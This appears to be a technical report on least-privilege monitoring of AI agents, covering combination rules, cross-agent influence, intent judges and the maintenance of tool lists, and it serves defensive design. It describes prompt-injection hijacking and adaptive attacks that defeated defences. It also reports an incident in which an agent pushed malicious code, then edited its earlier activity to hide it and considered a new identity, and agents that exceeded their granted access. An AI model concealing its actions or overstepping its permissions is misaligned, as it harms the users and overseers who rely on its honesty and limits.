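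The test was small. The 8.3 points amount to four of 48 ordinary runs. The attack result covers 144 combinations of task and attack, each run twice, so by the rule of three the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2%.

### Rules on combinations

Limits on single calls can't remove a harm that requires several calls. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known case. An attacker can trick an agent into sending out private data if the agent can read that data, is exposed to text the attacker controls, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison's examples include GitHub's tool server for agents, which could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests. Outward channels are easy to overlook, because even loading an image from a website or showing the user a link can pass information to whoever runs the site.

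Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea into a rule for designing agents. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have its actions checked by a person or another reliable means. Meta gives examples of how an agent can do without one of them. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows its user's personal details asks for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely uses a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that changes internal systems reads only material from trusted authors.

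A monitor can apply the same rule. The team labels each tool with its properties, and the monitor raises a flag when a session is about to acquire all three. This catches some harm that checking each capability separately against a list would allow, and the team does not have to predict the exact sequence of calls.

The rule hinders agents with broad jobs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository, which users sometimes want. Under the rule, an agent that has also read untrusted text needs its owner's approval to move the code. If that happens in most sessions, owners will soon approve these requests routinely and the flag will no longer be useful.

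In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule for covering more than data theft but objected to one of its permitted pairs. Meta's diagram had labelled untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe", although an attacker can do damage with just those two. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive category includes any system that matters, so an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only things like a test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

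Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection only if the team labels its systems correctly. A public repository contains no secrets, but a malicious change to it could harm everyone who installs the software. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, only private contents count as sensitive, so their version of the rule would let an agent read a hostile issue and then push code to a public repository.

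### Remembering what a session has touched

A combination rule has to keep state between calls, because the calls that make up a combination may be far apart. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, each property stays attached to the session until the software discards the agent's context. Sub-agents inherit the property, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session.

In the simulated attack, the hijacked agent loses access to the private repositories shortly after minute 110, when its budget runs out. At minute 125 it tries to open a public pull request, and the system refuses because private code may still be in the agent's context. A rule that checked only current permissions would have allowed it.

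Such a rule can be less disruptive if the steps of a task are ordered well. Meta suggests that an agent could start with unrestricted web access and then, before it opens any internal system, lose the ability to communicate outside for the rest of the session. The agent could still use what it had read, but a planted instruction could not make it send the internal data out.

A session's memory can also include a running total. In the same simulation, the agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at five units a minute, so it can use at most 900 in an hour. Once the session has read untrusted text, read access to one private repository uses at least three units a minute. The agent can therefore have at most 300 repository-minutes of access in an hour, enough to keep five repositories open the whole time. With a broad token, it could have access to all 48 private repositories for the full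 hour, or 2,880 repository-minutes.

However, copying a repository may take only seconds, so a time limit can't prevent a quick leak. Parkinson and colleagues accept this and recommend either banning any access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use. They also warn that the session's memory can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent.

### Permissions that combine across agents

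Several agents can together have a dangerous combination of capabilities even if each agent's permitted list is narrow. Suppose the issue summariser writes its summaries to a shared file, and a coding agent reads that file to decide what to fix. The summariser can't change any code, but text from a hostile issue may reach an agent that can.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such cases before deployment. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as working in both directions, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything that it, or any agent it can influence directly or through others, is able to do:

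effective autonomy of U = union of A(V), for U itself and every agent V that U can influence

Here A(V) is the set of actions available to agent V. For the summariser, this set includes its own two calls and everything the coding agent can do, so a review of the summariser's permissions alone would badly underestimate the risk.

The method also looks for agents that can influence their own approval. In Parisel's example, one agent requests a software release and another decides whether to approve it, but the requesting agent can write the evidence the deciding agent reads. Each agent's permissions are reasonable on their own, but the combination weakens the separation between requesting and approving.

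To avoid drawing a link between almost every pair of agents, Parisel keeps only those that span distant parts of an organisation. The distance between two resources is:

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In the example, Finance and Engineering are both within Operations, which is at depth 1. With F at 1.75, a Finance resource and an Engineering resource are 0.22 apart. With the same F, two resources within Finance's Controls unit, at depth 3, are 0.014 apart. The example sets the threshold at 0.22, so it keeps such a link between Finance and Engineering and drops the one within Controls.

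That threshold could hide a harmful link inside one team, and Parisel leaves such links to ordinary access controls. The method is also a worst-case analysis, because an agent that can influence another can't necessarily make it do anything. Parisel illustrates it with an invented organisation rather than testing it on real agents, so it is better suited to choosing which pairs of agents to examine than to raising flags.

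A simpler safeguard is to attach a session's properties to whatever the agent writes. If the summary file carries the label "untrusted input", the coding agent's combination rule will include it. Bhushan recommends reducing authority each time one agent delegates to another. This would stop a sub-agent from gaining permissions, but it wouldn't stop hostile text from reaching an agent that already has them.

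### Comparing actions with the user's request

Some harmful actions break no rule about arguments or combinations and are wrong only because the user didn't ask for them. Catching them requires a judge, usually a second model, that compares each action with the user's request.

Google has added a "user alignment critic" to the agent in its Chrome browser. The critic is isolated from untrusted content, which makes it harder for a web page to manipulate. According to 9to5Google, it receives only metadata about a proposed action and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The agent then has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures control returns to the user. Claude Code's auto mode judges actions in a similar way, with the error rates described earlier.

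*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured how much different layers contribute on 76 AgentDojo tasks:

| Check | Attacks that got a harmful step through | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of tools only | 9.6% | 5.9–13.5% |
| Scope rules, with an exemption for reads | 4.3% | 2.1–6.8% |
| Full audit against the user's intent | 2.0% | 0.7–3.6% |

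The full audit clearly did better than the allow-list alone, but its advantage over the scope rules is less certain because the intervals overlap. The paper also warns that an agent might find a way around a block, which this test couldn't capture. A tool filter like the one in the *NOMOS* comparison let 6.5% of attacks succeed here and didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, so the effect of filtering on task completion seems to depend heavily on the tasks.

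A judge that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail when attackers adapt to it. Willison describes a test in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally published for most of the defences were near zero. Those defences relied on prompts, training or classifiers to resist or recognise attacks. A fixed limit on recipients doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it should work better against attackers who adapt. Using a judge alongside fixed rules is therefore safer than replacing the rules with a judge.

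### What remains for the repository assistant

Suppose the issue summariser works on a public repository and its user also has 48 private ones. The table shows what the agent could do if somebody hijacked it, and what each measure removes, before taking any flags into account.

| Harmful outcome | Broad token | Broad token and combination rule | Read-only token for one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
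| Publishing private code | Possible | Refused | Impossible |
| Reading private code without publishing it | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Pushing harmful code to a public repository | Possible | Possible, unless the team labels that repository as sensitive | Impossible |
| Writing a misleading summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

With the broad token, the summariser's never-needed list would flag everything except the misleading summary. A general coding assistant with the same token would trigger none of those flags, because some of its tasks require reading private code and others require pushing changes. The combination rule is therefore much more useful for the coding assistant.

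The narrow token prevents more harm than the combination rule and is simpler to check. With the narrow token in place, the rule adds no protection on GitHub, because the agent can no longer reach private code or write anything there. The rule could still help on the agent's own machine. If the agent has read an issue and then opens a file of passwords, the session has both untrusted input and private data, so the rule would block any further connection that could send the passwords out.

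Restricting an agent's tools cannot stop it from writing a misleading summary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) accounts for this when scoring defences. It counts an attack as stopped if the policy denied every identifiable tool call that served the attacker's goal, but it still counts attacks that affect only the agent's written output as successful.

The team has to check the summary itself. A short script could list any issues that maintainers have labelled as security reports but the summary doesn't mention. False claims are harder to detect, but if each claim linked to its source, a reader could see who made it.

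### Does mimicry make flags useless?

Even if an attacker can avoid flags by using only permitted capabilities, flags are still useful unless most harmful agents hide what they are doing. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists errors that build up over many steps as one cause of out-of-scope actions. An agent that accumulates errors or misreads its instructions has no reason to disguise its actions, and a crude prompt injection may demand private files whether or not the agent's role involves them.

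A monitor that flags capabilities outside an agent's permitted list can miss honest mistakes. It flags an agent that searches for another token after a login error, since that search isn't on the list. But if an agent deletes the wrong branch during a cleanup, the monitor raises no flag because the agent is allowed to delete branches.

An agent pursuing its assigned task can also conceal its actions. In the AISI incident, when somebody publicly challenged the agent's malicious code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Tor disguises where traffic comes from, but the alert still worked because AISI's monitoring could detect the use of Tor itself.

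The objection is therefore much weaker for an agent with a narrow job. If a hijacked summariser can make only two read-only calls without being flagged, the worst it can do unflagged is mislead whoever reads its summary. To publish private code, it would have to make a call outside its list, which would be flagged. A general coding assistant can do far more damage without being flagged, so its team should rely less on the list and more on combination rules, a separate judge and approval for anything that can't be undone.

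## Keeping the list correct as tasks, tools and models change

Even the list for an agent with a narrow job goes out of date when the agent's team gives it new tasks, suppliers change its tools, someone switches it to a newer model, or exceptions accumulate. These causes show up differently in the flag log and need different fixes, so it helps to find the cause before editing the list.

| Cause | What appears in the flag log | What to check first |
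|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The same few capabilities, each time after a similar request | Whether anyone has approved the new work |
| Changed tools | Unfamiliar tool names or destinations, or an entry that stops matching anything | The tool server's version and address |
| New model | A change in the number or mix of flags on the day of the switch | The same tasks on the old model |
| Accumulated exceptions | Fewer flags, but more suppressed ones | The age and scope of each exception |

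### New tasks and changed tools

New work and planted instructions can both cause repeated flags. Flags caused by new work come after requests from the agent's users, while those caused by a planted instruction come after something the agent read.

A list written for one job may be of little use for another. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared its own defence with Progent, a rule-based system by Shi and colleagues. On one benchmark, the researchers could reuse Progent's published rules for four agents, but had to write rules by hand for three others, which handled GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks.

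Tools can change without the team doing anything. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole public registry of MCP servers, from which people install tools for their agents. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. And 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name, a change the protocol doesn't report to people who have already installed them. These figures leave out changes to the tools themselves because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

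In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how tools changed across the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also grew.

Renaming a tool can disable a rule on a never-needed list. If a server renames "merge_pull_request" to "complete_pull_request", a rule with the old name will no longer fire, and the log will look the same as if no agent had used the tool. The monitor should report any tool name it doesn't recognise, and the team should repeat its staged violations after every update.

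Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days. At that rate, an agent that uses ten servers has a 72% chance that at least one entry will change in a month, if changes are independent. Most changes came from a few servers, but rechecking only those, with enough time to recheck 5% of servers, would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed.

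Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and rechecking all descriptions periodically. The study covered only short registry descriptions, but a team can apply the same method to the full list of tools and arguments that a server sends its agent.

### New models and old exceptions

A new model can change the flags even if the role, tools and list stay the same. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* tested a model and a specially trained version of it with the same rules, prompt and environment, and their rates of safely completing tasks differed by 34.12 percentage points. The trained version still benefited greatly from a least-privilege prompt on unfamiliar interfaces, so changing the model and a tool at the same time may cause more trouble than changing them separately.

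Replaying old runs can't show how a new model will change the flags, because the old model produced those runs. Before switching, the team has to run the new model on a fixed set of tasks and compare its flags with the old model's. Fewer flags don't necessarily mean safer behavior, since the new model may be using a route that no rule covers. A more capable model can also make an existing permission more dangerous. The AI Security Institute, for example, admitted that it hadn't revisited open internet access quickly enough as models advanced.

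Exceptions cause the opposite problem because they remove flags. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 44 incidents in which a grant remained available after its original conditions had changed. In 16, mostly involving less autonomous agents, the agent disclosed material that the grant no longer covered or had never covered. In the other 28, the agent carried its access or authority into later activities, although the users hadn't granted anything more.

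People often grant an agent an exception to fix an access error, then never revoke it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against widening an agent's permissions after such errors without checking whether the access is legitimate.

Rules that hide alerts can do the same to a monitor. Users of IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that looks for excess permissions, can archive findings by hand or write rules that archive them automatically (InfoQ, 2023). A flag monitor with a similar feature should still record what it suppresses. If suppressed flags rise from 5 to 50 a month, somebody should review the exceptions.

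### The maintenance cycle

Each role needs an owner who decides what belongs on its list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a clear owner for every tool, connector and skill, and a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy. If an update lets a read-only connector write data, the new action should stay blocked until the owner reviews it.

The owner should keep the list under version control, with a reason for every entry, so the team can find out who removed a rule and what else changed that day. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends giving each approved tool a fixed version, a review date and an expiry date, and automatically removing tools that expire.

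Changes outside the list matter too. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that a broader credential, persistent memory or a weaker approval rule can give an agent more authority even if its model and code stay the same. The paper's comparison tool can flag such changes before a new configuration goes live.

Before changing the list, the owner should replay recent runs under both the old and new versions to see which flags would appear or disappear. The replay should include both clean runs and staged violations. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool for permissions, which tests the last 90 days of access attempts against the current and proposed policies and reports the differences.

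Every exception should list the agent, the capability, the target, the approver and an end date. When that date passes, the flag comes back unless someone renews the exception. A team that grants four exceptions a month will have about four active at any time if each lasts a month, but 48 after a year if none expire.

The owner should also remove permissions the agent doesn't use. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* says the tool can report unused roles, access keys, passwords, and permissions for whole services or, in many cases, single actions. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the Security Hub version looks back 90 days and re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours. If a permission has gone unused for 90 days, the owner has good reason to ask about it, but the role may still need it.

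AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends an immediate alert for any change to an agent's permissions, a weekly review of Access Analyzer's findings, and a separate check for drift every quarter. It also recommends that people hold formal reviews, more often for agents that can change production data than for agents that only look things up. Software can check every agent daily, but only somebody who knows the work can judge whether an unused permission is needed for a job that starts next month.

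### When repeated violations become normal

Letting software update the list from the agent's recent behaviour would reduce the work in this cycle, but it risks the software learning from violations as well as legitimate activity.

Suppose the issue summariser runs every hour, or 2,160 times in 90 days. The software drops a capability from the never-needed list once it appears in 1% of those runs, so 22 runs are enough. An overeager summariser that read somebody's private repository every four days would reach that number within the 90 days, and its later reads would no longer raise a flag.

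One bad run can loosen the rules that some methods learn. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that infers access rules from runs collected during a staging phase. The system groups similar runs and bases numeric limits on the largest values in each group. If a payment agent's normal payments went up to $480 and one bad run in the same group paid $9,000, the limit could become $9,000.

Access Analyzer can also write a policy from up to 90 days of an identity's activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* notes that the tool reviews all logged events, including denied actions. A hijacked agent's failed attempts may influence the draft. The tool produces a template for a person to review and edit, and this review is essential if the agent might have misbehaved. The documentation also warns that the tool can't identify some activity in detail, such as reads of individual stored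 files, so the draft can also be too narrow.

System administrators have long had this problem with SELinux, a Linux security feature that checks each program's actions against a central policy. When SELinux blocks a program, an administrator can run audit2allow, which turns a log of denied operations into rules that allow them, according to Red Hat's *8.3.8. Allowing Access*. Red Hat suggests it only after simpler repairs, such as correcting a file's security label, have failed.

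In an example from CentOS's *8.2. Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy*, SELinux blocks a program that tries to read and write "/etc/passwd", the file that lists a machine's user accounts. The tool would write a rule that permits both, even though the attempt may indicate a flaw in the program. The administrator therefore has to understand the program before accepting the rule.

According to the manual text that the Fedora Project reproduces, if a program works despite a refusal, the administrator can also stop logging that refusal and keep the block. A team can do the same for an agent that repeatedly makes harmless refused attempts, which is much safer than granting the access. But the rule that stops the logging should be narrow, or it will also hide a more serious attempt.

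Three safeguards make learning less risky:

1. **Learn only from approved runs.** A person or an independent check should approve each run before the software uses it. The absence of flags isn't enough, because a run can contain a violation that no rule covers.
2. **Delay the learning.** If runs wait 30 days before they count, the team has time to discover an incident and remove them. Some incidents take longer to find. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so the team should also be able to remove a run later and rebuild the list without it.
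3. **Keep a fixed core.** Some entries should stay on the list whatever the agent does, and only a person should be able to change them.

Android has a fixed core of this kind. Phone makers can write their own SELinux rules, but Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Kernel Security Features* forbids them to modify, omit or replace Android's "neverallow" rules, which specify access that no other rule may grant. A phone maker's policy must compile with all of these rules present. Similarly, an AWS permission boundary caps what an agent can do even if somebody later widens the agent's own policy. For the summariser, the core could forbid reading password files and writing to other people's repositories.

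### Elastic least privilege

Elastic least privilege, the budget system that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, lets an agent's access grow and shrink without a permanent change each time. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and borrows more when a task requires it, up to a limit the owner sets. Within that limit, the organisation forbids certain combinations, such as all three properties from Meta's Rule of Two in one session.

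The price of borrowed access depends partly on how powerful it is. In the worked example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. More powerful access also expires sooner, so the agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes at a time but write access for only 20. The cost per minute is the total weight of everything borrowed, times a factor for repeated requests, times this multiplier:

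1 / (1 − closeness to a forbidden combination)

Closeness is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. With one of the three properties, closeness is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, closeness is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the formula would give an infinite multiplier, and the system refuses the request.

The multiplier applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, so adding one risky permission raises the rate for the others too. In the example, an agent has to fix a failing build, which means the automatic process that compiles and tests a project's code has reported an error. The session has already been exposed to untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public repository adds a second property, which raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) ×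 3 = 12 units a minute.

The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six minutes and returns everything. Because this is its second request, the price for the last six minutes is slightly higher, at 14 units a minute. The task costs 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, while borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. The agent can see these prices in advance, so it can choose the cheaper plan.

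If an agent borrows the same access in a chosen share of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding that access to the baseline, and the owner has to approve the change. The system also proposes removing baseline access that the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use is evidence of need but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. This process protects against a contaminated baseline as long as the owner reviews each proposal carefully, but a series of reasonable additions can still leave an agent with far too much access.

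Elastic least privilege is still an untested proposal. Models might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving tasks unfinished. A hijacked agent could also use up the budget and block legitimate work. And the limits hold only if all the agent's access goes through the system, which is hard to ensure when tools keep their own credentials.

### One quarter for the repository assistant

Suppose the issue summariser gains the job of fixing failing builds. The numbers here are invented, but the sequence follows the maintenance cycle.

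In week 1, two users ask the assistant to fix a build. Each time, it tries to push code, GitHub rejects the push because the token is read-only, and the monitor flags the attempt. The flags are correct because nobody has approved this work. The owner sees that both attempts followed a user's request, recognises a new task and agrees to add it to the role.

The summariser reads text from strangers, so the owner keeps the two jobs apart. Each task starts in a new session, and the old list still applies to summaries. OpenAI's guide gives a similar example, in which a coding agent that fixes a bug may inspect code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but may not put code into production. The owner uses this as a model for the new list:

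| Capability | In summaries | In build fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the assigned repository's code and build logs | Plausible, if an issue mentions them | Needed |
| Push to a new branch of that repository | Never needed | Needed |
| Open a draft pull request there | Never needed | Needed |
| Run the project's tests in a sandbox | Never needed | Needed |
| Edit the file that controls the build | Never needed | Never needed at first, then plausible with approval |
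| Merge a pull request | Never needed | Never needed |
| Write to another repository, read another private one or open a password file | Never needed | Never needed |

In week 2, the owner replays 90 days of summaries. The flags don't change, but these runs contain no build fixes, so the owner also has the assistant repair 20 broken builds in a copy of the repository. On average, each repair takes one push, one draft pull request and three test runs. The old list raises 100 flags, all false now that the job is approved, and the new one raises none. The staged violations still raise flags, including a push during a summary, which a single list for both jobs would have missed.

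The owner then approves an exception for pushing, opening draft pull requests and running tests. It lasts 28 days, from week 3 to the end of week 6, and applies only to build fixes. Each repair gets its own token, so the assistant doesn't have write access continuously during that time. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.

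The build fails ten times a week, so the assistant makes 40 repairs during the exception. The old list would have raised 200 false flags. The new list raises two, both because the assistant had to edit the file that controls the build to update an old software version.

When the exception ends, the owner permanently adds the three capabilities to the list for build fixes. Editing the control file was legitimate in 2 of 40 repairs, which is too often for the never-needed list, so the owner moves it to the plausible list. Because a bad edit could expose the project's passwords, the owner also requires a person to approve each one. Merging stays on the never-needed list, mainly because a person is supposed to review every change before it is merged. None of the 40 repairs included a merge, but by the rule of three, that shows only that the legitimate rate is probably below about 7%.

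An elastic system might not have proposed this change. The assistant completes 168 summaries and ten build repairs a week, so it would borrow write access in only 5.6% of its tasks, and a system with a 20% threshold would never propose adding it. If the system counted build repairs separately, the share would be 100%. Adding write access to a single baseline for both jobs would also have given it to every summary task.

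In week 9, the supplier of the GitHub tool server releases an update with a new tool that merges a pull request as soon as its tests pass. The hash of the tool list no longer matches, so the agent's software stays on the old version. The owner adds the new tool to the never-needed list, repeats the staged violations and then allows the update.

By the end of week 13, the assistant has completed 110 repairs, which would have caused 550 false flags without the new list. The quarterly review also turns up the assistant's original broad token, which the team had replaced months earlier but never revoked. Nobody has used it for 90 days. The owner revokes it and keeps the flag for any attempt to use it.
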